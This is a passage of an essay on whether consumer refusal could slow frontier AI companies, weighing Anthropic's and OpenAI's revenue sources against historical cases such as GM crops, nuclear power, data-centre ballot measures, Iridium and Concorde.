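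Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months, or some $8.3 billion. That was more than the $6.9 billion from all its subscriptions, including business seats. On average, each of the five paid as much as nine million people on the Pro plan. No single customer exceeded 10% of revenue, and the top five's share fell to 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them as other businesses spend more.

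Large customers can leave too. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, another frontier developer, after Anthropic launched a rival legal product.

So far, though, Anthropic's existing customers have mostly spent more. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning the customers it had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. Only about 30% of people who subscribe to Claude still pay a year later. The two measures aren't equivalent, since the first is based on dollars and the second on people, but they explain why Anthropic's growth now depends so little on consumers.

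Ordinary business decisions also affect revenue more than a boycott does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is the most QuitGPT could have cost OpenAI in a whole year. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms, so enforcing those rules could cost it around $2 billion.

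### Two ways of counting a sale

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion are not directly comparable because the companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Suppose a hospital buys $100 of model use through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon keeps $20. The developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost if it uses gross accounting, or $80 of revenue if it uses net accounting. It ends up with $80 either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross accounting. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms from the filing that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross.

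Whether a developer reports cloud sales gross or net affects the consumer share of its revenue as well as the total, because cloud partners sell to businesses. Take a developer with $20 of subscriptions sold directly and $80 of sales through cloud partners that keep a fifth. Subscriptions are 20% of its revenue on a gross basis and about 24% on a net basis. Because Anthropic reports gross and OpenAI reports net, the gap between their consumer shares looks somewhat larger than it would if both used the same method. Using the same method would narrow the gap but not close it.

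Run-rate figures are even less reliable. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. The difference was as large as OpenAI's run-rate at the end of 2025. Revenue for a completed quarter is safer to compare.

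### What advertising earns

Most ChatGPT users don't subscribe, but OpenAI has begun to earn money from them through advertising. In February 2026 it started testing ads in the free version and its cheap Go plan. By August, advertising was approaching a run-rate of $1 billion, or about 2.5% of the company's revenue.

Businesses pay for the advertisements in ChatGPT, but the income still depends on consumers. Advertisers pay because some of the people who see an advertisement will buy something, so they would have no reason to pay if consumers stopped using ChatGPT or stopped buying things. People who have never paid OpenAI can therefore have a small effect on its revenue.

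OpenAI (2026) counts more than a billion weekly users, so advertising currently brings in only about a dollar a year from each. A subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. If ten million free users left in protest, OpenAI would lose perhaps $10 million a year in advertising, but it would save the cost of answering their questions, which may well be more.

Advertising could raise the consumer share again, even without more subscriptions. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in about $160 billion from advertising, or roughly $48 for each of its 3.3 billion daily users. At that rate, a billion ChatGPT users would bring in $48 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI's total run-rate in the autumn of 2026. That rate is optimistic for OpenAI, because many of its weekly users don't come every day and Meta has spent two decades learning to sell advertisements. But even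 a quarter of it would yield $12 billion a year, as much as OpenAI's consumers were paying at the start of 2026.

Anthropic has chosen not to sell advertisements, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the filing that the company plans to.

### Companies that pay for AI out of other profits

Google and Meta already fund AI from advertising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $265 billion from advertisements in 2024, around three-quarters of its revenue. For Meta the share was about 98%. Whether people pay for a chatbot hardly matters by comparison. If 20 million people subscribed to Gemini at $20 a month, they would pay $4.8 billion a year, less than 2% of Google's advertising income in 2024.

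In principle, consumers have more power over Google and Meta than over Anthropic, because almost all of the two companies' advertising revenue depends on consumers' attention. But to use that power, consumers would have to give up Google Search, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, which is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up Gemini.

Gemini had more than a billion monthly users by August 2026. Google can build it into Search, its office software, Chrome and Android phones, so people may get Gemini without ever deciding to adopt it. Google also designs its own AI chips. Meta has another reason to keep spending, because its AI research also helps it choose which posts and advertisements to show. Its AI can pay for itself through better advertising even if its chatbot never makes any money.

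Amazon and Microsoft depend more on businesses. Amazon's cloud division, whose customers are mostly companies and public bodies, supplied about a sixth of the company's revenue in 2024 but more than half of its operating profit. Microsoft earns most of its money from cloud services and software for organisations. Both develop their own models, but they contribute more to frontier AI by investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, renting them computing power, and reselling their models. A consumer boycott would barely reduce the profits that pay for this, although Amazon's shoppers do contribute a little through their purchases and the advertisements they see.

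Amazon also profits from AI through its stake in Anthropic. Rijo reports that in one quarter in the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from this stake than from advertising. That income was a rise in the stake's value rather than payment from customers, and it could turn into a loss if Anthropic's prospects worsened. The gain doesn't directly pay for data centres, but shareholders may be more patient with AI spending when reported profits are high.

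xAI's owner, SpaceX, launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Many of Starlink's customers are households, so some consumers help to fund Grok by paying for their broadband. SpaceX can also draw on investors, who put in $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

SpaceX also earns money from rival AI developers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus as showing that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity until May 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full rate that is $3.75 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic earns from all its subscriptions. QuitGPT's organisers warned people against Grok and suggested Claude, but some of what Claude's customers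 pay goes to SpaceX, which owns Grok.

### What if every subscriber left?

Even if all of Anthropic's subscribers, including the businesses that pay for seats, had cancelled before the third quarter of 2026, its revenue that quarter would have been about $13.4 billion, more than the $11.6 billion it took in during the second quarter with all its subscribers. Subscriptions were 21% of revenue over the first nine months, and applying that share to the third quarter's $17.0 billion gives a loss of about $3.6 billion.

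Between those two quarters Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion, or about $1.8 billion a month. Losing every subscriber would therefore have set its revenue back by about two months. Losing only consumers would have set it back less, since some of those subscriptions belong to businesses.

OpenAI would suffer much more. If consumers supplied half of its $10 billion in the third quarter, losing them all would leave $5 billion, about the quarterly pace it had reached at the end of 2025, when its annual run-rate was about $20 billion. If the consumer share was closer to 40%, OpenAI would keep $6 billion, which is between its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 ($5.7 billion) and the second ($6.7 billion). Losing its consumers would set its revenue back by roughly six to eight months of growth. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was already one of the leading frontier developers and was spending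 heavily on its next models.

A loss measured in months of growth is temporary only if the growth continues. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Growth has since slowed. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or about $5 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than three months to make up a loss of 21% of $80 billion.

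OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Consumer revenue matters more to OpenAI now than it did during the summer's rapid growth, because the company has no growth to offset any losses.

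The example also ignores how lost revenue would affect the developers' operating losses. Many of a developer's costs stay the same when customers leave, including salaries, experiments and rent on data centres under long contracts. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out certain expenses, was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. With $5 billion less revenue and the same costs, it would have been $15.9 billion. Anthropic's operating loss would have risen from under $0.6 billion to about $4.1 billion.

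Some costs would fall if consumers left, because the companies would have fewer questions to answer. OpenAI's savings could be large if its free users left along with its paying customers. If only the paying customers left, it would still have to serve hundreds of millions of free users, without the revenue that helped pay for them.

Consumers can also lead to business sales. A programmer may pay for Claude herself, find that it saves her hours, and persuade her employer to buy it for the whole team. Sacra describes Anthropic's customers moving this way from a subscription to spending more on usage. OpenAI has more than two million business customers, and many of their staff surely used ChatGPT at home first. Losing today's consumers could therefore reduce a developer's business revenue a few years later, although most large firms already know about these products.

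A developer would also lose its consumers' conversations, which Egan and colleagues think may be especially useful for improving models.

The loss could also frighten investors, who supply far more cash than subscribers do. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. At the third quarter's pace, its subscriptions would take more than five years to bring in that much.

Some of Anthropic's business revenue also depends on consumer demand. A company that runs a language-learning app on Claude counts as a business customer and pays by the token, but it can afford this only while people pay for lessons. A boycott of Claude's own app would not reduce that income, but if people turned away from AI products in general, Anthropic would also lose part of the 79% it earns from use.

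## When has public refusal stopped a technology?

If companies that build on AI expect trouble, they may drop it before their customers turn against it, as fast-food chains did with a genetically modified (GM) potato in 2000. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed directly, often by adding a gene from another species. They are a good test of what public refusal can do, because campaigners opposed nearly all of them and only some disappeared.

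### The potato that McDonald's turned down

Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, began selling the NewLeaf potato in 1995. The plant carried a bacterial gene for a toxin that repels the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers could spray less insecticide. Farmers planted 1,800 acres of it in the first year and about 50,000 at the end of the decade, when American farmers grew about a million acres of potatoes. By 2002 nobody in North America was growing NewLeaf.

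Kilman (2000), in *Monsanto's Biotech Spud Is Being Pulled From the Fryer at Fast-Food Chain*, reported that McDonald's and other chains were quietly telling their suppliers to stop using NewLeaf, Monsanto's genetically modified (GM) potato. J.R. Simplot, which made french fries for McDonald's, and Frito-Lay, the maker of Lay's crisps, told their farmers not to grow it. Ronald Offutt, one of the largest potato growers in the United States, had planted about a fifth of his company's crop with GM potatoes. He gave them up after Procter & Gamble, which bought his potato flakes for Pringles, asked how long it would take him to supply flakes made only from conventional potatoes.

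Hardly any consumers had refused the GM potato themselves, because people eating fries at McDonald's couldn't tell whether they were made from GM potatoes. When Monsanto openly advertised fresh GM potatoes in 1999 on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where pesticides washing off the potato fields had killed fish, the whole crop sold at a premium. A year later McCain, the world's largest maker of frozen potato products, said it would stop buying GM potatoes because it thought consumers would resist them. According to Kilman, most food executives believed the technology was safe but knew that many customers disliked the idea.

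Refusing NewLeaf potatoes cost these companies almost nothing, because conventional potatoes make the same fries and were still about 95% of the crop. Growers lost more, since a later version of NewLeaf saved them about $141 an acre in Idaho. On 50,000 acres that would be around $7 million a year, which was too little for anyone to challenge McDonald's over its decision.

Monsanto stopped selling its NewLeaf potato in 2001. Grist reported that it had never taken more than 5% of the seed market and that farmers were lukewarm about it because the seed was expensive. Plantings had levelled off by 1999, before the chains' decision became public. High prices can explain why NewLeaf stayed small, but not why it disappeared within two seasons.

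Something similar had already happened to tobacco. Chinese farmers began growing a virus-resistant GM variety in 1992, but China withdrew it between 1995 and 1997 after American cigarette makers worried that smokers would reject it (Mohorčich, 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). Mohorčich argues more generally that buyers at each stage of a supply chain put pressure on their sellers, and that this works best where buyers have more power over sellers than sellers have over them.

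### Wheat and its foreign customers

Monsanto started developing a GM wheat in 1997. The plant could survive the company's weedkiller Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Six years of field tests showed that it could raise yields by 5% to 15%. But on 10 May 2004 the company announced that it was putting the product off until other GM wheats were ready, which it expected to take four to eight years (Monsanto 2004). Its stated reasons were commercial. North American farmers were planting nearly 25% less spring wheat than in 1997, and only some of them had any use for the new variety.

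Farmers worried a great deal about foreign customers, whom the announcement hardly mentioned. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Monsanto climbdown on GM wheat* (2004), the European Union and Japan had bought about 45% of US wheat exports over the previous ten years. The article puts total exports in 1999/2000 at only 5.5 million tonnes, but the United States exports several times that much wheat in a year, so its figures probably refer to spring wheat, the type Monsanto had modified. Rank Hovis, one of Europe's largest millers, wrote to North Dakota that it did not want "any level of such grain" in its supplies. Phillips reports in *Monsanto pulls out of GM wheat* that some Japanese companies said they would stop buying American wheat altogether if the United States approved GM wheat, because GM and conventional wheat might get mixed.

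This possibility of mixing set farmers against each other. A grower who planted GM wheat would keep the gain in yield, but neighbours who had never planted it would also lose customers. GMWatch's *Genetically modified wheat still shunned* (2006) reports that the economist Robert Wisner expected GM wheat to put a quarter of US exports of hard red spring and durum wheat at risk and to cut prices by about a third. His estimates come from a study he updated for a group of farm organisations, some of which were campaigning against the crop. If he is right, a farmer who harvested 10% more and sold it for a third less would take in about 27% less. Even with a 15% gain in yield, the farmer would take in nearly a quarter less.

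Farmers first tried to stop the wheat by law. Olson describes bills in North Dakota and Montana in 2001, which Monsanto and its allies defeated, and new ones in 2003 that would have required state certification and made seed companies strictly liable for contamination. An agreement with the wheat industry, in which Monsanto had promised to release the wheat in the United States and Canada at the same time or not at all, proved more useful. According to Phillips, Monsanto later asked the American wheat industry to let it out of this promise, and the industry refused.

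*Rejecting New Technology* (Berwald, Carter and Gruère, 2006) puts more weight on Monsanto's promise to release the wheat in Canada and the United States together than on customers' refusal. Canada regulates new wheat varieties strictly and the United States hardly does, so the promise meant that Canada's rules could block the crop in both countries. This is a serious alternative to the consumer-power explanation, but it doesn't fully replace it. American growers presumably insisted on a joint release because they feared losing buyers to Canada, and the Canadian Wheat Board, which sold the country's wheat abroad, also opposed the crop. Customers' refusal seems to have been effective only with a regulator's help.

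The refusal ended Monsanto's GM wheat but had little effect on the company's research as a whole. The Mail & Guardian says the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on GM wheat over seven years. Monsanto says it spent less than $5 million on wheat in the 2004 financial year, under 1% of its $500 million research budget. It left its profit forecast unchanged and moved the wheat money to maize, cotton and oilseeds, which slightly sped up work on those crops.

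Foreign customers still have a great deal of power over GM wheat. In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture cleared HB4, a drought-tolerant variety from the Argentine company Bioceres, for growing. The United States was the fourth country to allow it, after Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay, according to Ingwersen and Polansek (2024), in *Drought Tolerant Genetically Modified Wheat is Clear for Import*. But according to DTN's *USDA Gives GM Wheat the Green Light* (2024), the industry's 2008 principles also require a seed company to get approval in every market that normally takes at least 5% of US wheat exports. AGDAILY noted that Mexico, the Philippines and Japan, all major buyers, had not approved HB4. U.S. Wheat Associates, which promotes American wheat abroad, welcomed the US decision but listed field trials among the steps remaining before the crop could be grown commercially.

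### The crops that carried on

GM soya, cotton and maize went on sale in the United States in 1996, soon after NewLeaf. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* gives the share of each crop's acreage that farmers planted with GM seed:

| | 1997 | 2001 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soya, herbicide-tolerant | 17% | 68% | 96% |
| Cotton, herbicide-tolerant | about 10% | 56% | 93% |
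| Cotton, insect-resistant | 15% | 37% | 91% |
| Maize, insect-resistant | about 8% | 19% (in 2000) | 87% |

In the spring of 2000, when McDonald's dropped the NewLeaf potato, American farmers were also planning to cut their GM maize, soya and cotton by millions of acres. Any cuts they made didn't last. By Mohorčich's figures, the world's GM area grew every year until 2014, from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 52.6 million in 2001 and 181.5 million in 2014. NewLeaf's 50,000 acres (about 20,000 hectares) were equal to about one two-thousandth of the 1999 area.

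Opponents disliked these crops as much as they disliked the potato, but the people who bought them did not. In Boston Review, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg writes that about 98% of American soya meal goes to animal feed, and that 88% of maize becomes feed or a raw material for industry. *Investigating the status of transgenic crops in Iran* cites an estimate that livestock eat 70–90% of the GM crops grown worldwide. Pig farmers choose feed mainly by price and quality, and the people who buy the bacon don't see what the pig ate. Food companies also found soya much harder to remove than potatoes, because by 2000 half of the American soya crop was GM and manufacturers used soya in many ingredients.

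Even in Europe, where opposition to GM food was strongest, people refused much less of it than they seemed to. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people opposed to it rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand goods, and nearly every large European chain and food manufacturer followed. The EU stopped approving new GM crops for several years. Seed companies largely gave up on growing GM crops in the countries that didn't want them, as The Conversation describes, but they took care to keep selling GM feed there. European farmers used this feed widely, so people who would not have bought GM food still ate meat from animals raised on GM soya.

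Governments of countries that import feed can still delay a new crop variety. In November 2026 Argentina approved a soya variety that resists insects and two weedkillers, but according to Infocampo's *Biotecnología* (2026) nobody may sell it until the EU approves it too.

Paarlberg regrets the opposition's success but calls it a "sweeping victory", because critics have kept GM wheat, rice, potatoes and almost all fruit and vegetables out of the world's fields. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, agree that GM technology has reached feed and fibre but hardly any food, though they mostly blame regulation. They also point out that 40–45% of new medicines involve some kind of genetic modification, with far less opposition. Mohorčich adds that laboratories still work on new GM foods, but more slowly and with less money than if they could expect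 a larger market. Public refusal therefore slowed the uses that people objected to, while genetic engineering developed quickly where others wanted it.

AI could easily divide in the same way. A public chatbot is a little like the potato, because people know they are using it and can give it up. A coding agent is more like soya, because people who use a bank's app don't know which model wrote it. An AI developer is also better placed than Monsanto was. Pig farmers had no use for seed potatoes, but the model behind a chatbot can also write code for a bank.

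### Nuclear power

People who objected to nuclear power could not refuse to buy it, because the grid mixes electricity from every kind of power station. Opponents went to courts, regulators and voters instead. They had an early success in California in 1964, when a utility cancelled its planned reactor at Bodega Bay. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to shut down its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster.

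Elsewhere, governments let companies build reactors but made building them very expensive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, estimates in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that safety regulation has made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Regulation alone probably doesn't explain all of that increase. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates especially raise the cost of a plant that takes ten years to build.

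Building fewer plants then slowed the technology itself. Most products get cheaper as people make more of them, and the fall often follows a power law:

cost of the next unit = a × (total built so far)^−b

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast people learn. Each time the total number of units built doubles, the cost per unit is multiplied by 2^−b. If 2^−b is 0.8, the cost falls to 80% of the original after one doubling and to about 51% after three, when eight units have been built. According to AI Impacts, nuclear power followed a curve like this until about 1970. After that, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer small designs, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. High costs then gave companies another reason not to build.

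Opponents of nuclear power won in some countries but not in others. France went on building reactors and still gets most of its electricity from them. Italy's referendum kept the country free of nuclear power, but it could not stop French engineers from improving their designs. Slowing frontier AI is more like stopping those engineers than keeping reactors out of one country, because a model trained in one country can serve customers in almost any other.

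### AI Impacts' study of resisted technologies

Nuclear power is one of three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated for AI Impacts. The group looks for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but did not, or pursued only cautiously. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also requires that the concern behind this restraint be about harm that would not soon fall on the person deciding, such as a risk to distant people or an ethical objection, so a company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count.

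Geoengineering has the highest estimated value of the three. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has done it, and scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments. Opponents say it hasn't been shown to be safe, but showing that would require the experiments that have been blocked. Climate scientists avoided the subject almost entirely until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

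In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts thinks that such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards have to approve these trials, and a board gets blamed if a volunteer dies but gets no credit if an epidemic ends early. Even so, researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

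AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a technology worth a great deal of money, especially when regulators enforce them. It also concludes that scientists have most influence while a field is young and small. People remember disasters for decades, and opponents keep citing them, though it is hard to tell whether the disasters cause the opposition or just give it better arguments. AI Impacts warns that some of these conclusions are speculative and that its write-up sounds more confident than it should.

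Voters, regulators, ethics boards and scientists refused the technologies in these cases. Consumers did not stop any of them by refusing to buy. GM crops would be a closer example of consumer refusal, but AI Impacts only lists them among cases it has not yet investigated. The study therefore supports the idea that the public can hold back a valuable technology, but provides very little evidence about whether customers can.

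AI Impacts also questions how tempting these technologies were. Nuclear power might have saved many lives by replacing coal, but a utility can't charge for cleaner air. Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling the same vaccine two months earlier. The benefits to society were worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but AI Impacts can't tell whether the share that anyone could have captured was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was closer to $10 billion, refusal overcame a much weaker financial incentive than the total benefits suggest.

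For AI, this doubt matters more than any of the lessons, because AI companies can charge for what they make. AI Impacts expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies thought so too. Anthropic alone has since taken in $33.2 billion from customers in nine months. If opponents stopped AI, the companies building it would lose far more than Monsanto did on its wheat.

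### Technologies that nobody remembers

Lists of resisted technologies can overstate or understate how common restraint was. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that they understate it, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but did not build. Maas has found dozens, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a plan by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they considered or began. Historians who notice such a case may assume that the technology would never have worked, even if people gave it up because of the risks or public pressure.

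But a list that contains only successes can't show how often refusal succeeds. If campaigners had stopped ten technologies, the list would look the same whether they had fought twenty or five hundred. Some entries may not be refusals, since people also abandon projects because they cost too much or because something better comes along, and Maas accepts that the reasons are often hard to separate. GM crops are more useful evidence because the same campaigners fought the same companies over several products at once and lost on some.

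Very few of Maas's examples involve consumers. The closest is the electric car, which sold about as well as the petrol car in the United States in the 1900s and then declined, partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. This was non-adoption, since those buyers preferred another car. Maas doubts that the history applies easily to AI. Restraint was easier where a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, or where a single institution controlled it, and neither is true of AI.

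### Would refusal work on AI?

GM potatoes and wheat failed because a few well-known companies stood between the growers and the public. McDonald's could change what a whole industry planted by talking to a handful of suppliers. Zilberman and colleagues argue that retailers and distributors have a lot of influence over food in general, while consumers have little because they are scattered.

It is hard to find a company with the power over AI developers that McDonald's had over its suppliers. OpenAI sells directly to about 50 million subscribers and more than two million businesses. Anthropic's five largest customers are the nearest equivalent, but they supplied only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Apple could remove ChatGPT from its App Store, but people could still open it in a browser. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell other developers' models and could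 in theory stop, but they also own shares in those developers, which gives them a reason not to.

Intermediaries also need a cheap alternative. McDonald's switched to an ordinary potato and its customers tasted no difference. A company that gives up its coding agents has to hire more programmers or finish less software. Some firms may still remove a chatbot that annoys customers, particularly if it earns them little, but they can keep using AI in the back office.

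Refusal also works better when the seller has no other buyers. American growers of spring wheat couldn't be sure of selling their crop at a decent price without Europe and Japan, whereas soya growers could still sell to livestock farmers. Frontier developers look much more like the soya growers, since businesses already supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue and probably over four-fifths of Anthropic's. Other technologies have survived on money from governments or companies when consumers would not pay. To leave AI without buyers, refusal would have to spread to employers who find the technology useful.

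It is less clear whether AI development depends on deployment, meaning the release of models for people to use. Nuclear engineers learned by building power stations, so they stopped learning when their country stopped building them. AI Impacts is "very uncertain" how far the same holds for AI, and suspects that companies could make dangerous systems without releasing much. Developers do learn from users, who find faults that the company missed and whose conversations may help train the next model. But researchers can run many of their experiments without customers, as long as someone pays for the chips. If refusal slows AI, it will probably be because developers have less money, rather than because they learn less from users.

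AI Impacts raises two more difficulties. An inspector can recognise a nuclear power station while it is still being built, but a data centre training a new model may look just like one updating a search engine. Most past technologies also did harm roughly in proportion to how much of them people built, so stopping half of the reactors removed about half of the risk, but a single very capable AI system might be dangerous by itself. A campaign against AI as successful as the anti-nuclear movement could still leave several companies racing each other.

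### Votes against data centres

AI most resembles nuclear power in its data centres, which are enormous, use a lot of electricity and need local permission. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose to limit data centres in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments.

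*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them. The 27 include five complete bans and twelve partial ones, some of which apply only to large sites. Three communities in Maine chose a milder six-month pause on construction, and Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water daily. Nine of the 40 results have no legal force, including all seven in Illinois, where the questions were advisory.

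Few voters seem to have been thinking about the race to build frontier AI. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists their worries as water, electricity, noise, land use and strain on local utilities. A warehouse that used as much power might also have lost. The 41 places that voted are not a fair sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a company wants to build and some residents are already angry. But in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures and already has more than 200 data centres, an October poll found that 71% of people favoured a temporary ban on new ones, so opposition there extends well beyond the towns that voted.

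These people acted as citizens rather than consumers. A resident of Piqua, Ohio, can vote for the town's ban and still keep her ChatGPT subscription. The ban applies to developers regardless of who their customers are.

For now, a company that loses a vote in Piqua can look for land in the next county or another state. Moving will delay the company and may leave it with a worse grid connection, and if enough towns refuse, the delays could become serious. Opponents of nuclear power also began by fighting single sites. Twenty-three years passed between the cancellation at Bodega Bay and Italy's referendum, and other countries built hundreds of reactors in that time.

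## Who paid for technologies that consumers did not buy?

Most technologies that run short of customers do so without any campaign against them. They then continue only if someone else pays, as livestock farmers did for GM crops when shoppers didn't want them in food.

The new payer may not cover everything the old customers would have covered. Suppose a satellite network costs $10 million a year to run, and its owner has been spending another $90 million a year on designing better satellites. If the customers leave and a government pays $10 million a year, the network keeps running but doesn't improve. If the government pays $30 million, the owner has $20 million for design, and the network improves slowly. Progress continues at the old pace only if total funding stays at $100 million. This difference matters for frontier AI because developers are racing to build the next models, and today's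 chatbots could stay online for years after that race had slowed down.

### Iridium

In 1987, engineers at the American electronics company Motorola thought of Iridium, a network of 66 satellites that would let people make a phone call from anywhere on Earth. Satellites in low orbits cross the sky in minutes, so dozens are needed to keep one always overhead. Motorola and its partners therefore had to spend about $5 billion before the service opened in November 1998, rather than launching a few satellites and adding more as customers signed up.

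By then ordinary mobile networks covered most places business travellers went. An Iridium phone was as big as a brick, cost about $3,000 and worked badly indoors, and calls cost several dollars a minute. In August 1999 the company defaulted on $1.5 billion of loans and filed for bankruptcy. It had about 20,000 subscribers, or one for every $250,000 it had spent.

Motorola was preparing to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere when, in December 2000, the US Department of Defense agreed to pay $72 million for two years of unlimited calls for 20,000 government users. With that contract secured, a group of private investors bought the whole system for less than 1% of what it had cost to build.

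The contract could save Iridium because, after the bankruptcy, the new owners didn't have to recover the network's $5 billion cost. They only had to keep the satellites working. But at $36 million a year, the department would have needed almost 140 years to pay for another network like the first. The old satellites were designed to last five to eight years but stayed in service for about twenty.

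The US military kept Iridium's network running long enough for the company to find other customers, who then paid for most of the network's improvement. Between 2017 and 2019, Iridium launched a new generation of satellites that can carry data hundreds of times faster, at a cost of about $3 billion. It borrowed much of the money and relied on a far wider group of customers to repay it, including shipping companies, airlines and owners of remote machinery. Its main contract with the US military, signed in 2019, was worth about $105 million a year, or roughly an eighth of its 2025 revenue of $872 million.

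Other satellite projects had no such rescuer. Teledesic, which Bill Gates backed, planned to provide fast internet access from hundreds of satellites but stopped work in 2002. SpaceX didn't begin launching its Starlink satellites until 2019. Iridium's failure surely made investors reluctant to try again, but it can't explain the whole 17-year gap, because launches were also much more expensive in 2002.

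### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. They expected it to cost about £70 million. A new British government wanted to pull out in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause. By 1976 the project had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion.

Airlines' demand for aircraft depends on passengers' demand for tickets. Airlines took options to buy more than 70 Concordes while the aircraft was still in development. But Concorde carried only about 100 people and burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom made it unwelcome over land. In January 1973 the American airlines Pan Am and TWA gave up their options, and others followed. Only the British and French state airlines bought any. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes, and 14 carried passengers.

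The two governments thus paid for Concorde's development at full pace for more than a decade, even as its customers disappeared. After that, they paid only to keep it flying. Its designers had planned a quieter version with a longer range, but nobody would fund it. The airlines flew essentially the same aircraft from 1976 until 2003.

In the United States, President Kennedy's administration promised to pay 75% of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, and the government later chose a Boeing design over one from Lockheed. Boeing's aircraft would have carried 250 to 300 people at nearly three times the speed of sound, and 26 airlines had reserved 122 of them. In 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion, Congress ended the funding before Boeing had finished a prototype, and Boeing did not continue without it.

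Economic doubts and political opposition both contributed to that vote, and they reinforced each other. Airlines had doubted from the start that the aircraft would make money, while campaigners were fighting it because of sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. Public funding helped the opponents because they could ask their representatives to vote against it. They would have had much less influence over a company spending its own profits.

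Air forces kept buying supersonic fighters throughout, and they paid for better engines, radar and stealth, which makes an aircraft hard to detect. They had little interest in carrying 300 people quietly and cheaply, so there was little progress on that problem. General Electric had based its engine for Boeing's supersonic airliner on one from a supersonic bomber. The airliner's engine was the most powerful jet engine of its time, but work on it stopped soon after the airliner was cancelled.

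Military budgets funded work on supersonic flight for decades, but they paid for what the military wanted, and air forces didn't keep pushing for more speed. The American SR-71 spy plane first flew in 1964, and the speed record it set in 1976 still stands. NASA spent most of the 1990s researching a new supersonic airliner, then ended the programme in 1999 without building one. Boom Technology, a private company, hopes to put one into service around 2029.

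### Lisp machines and Strategic Computing

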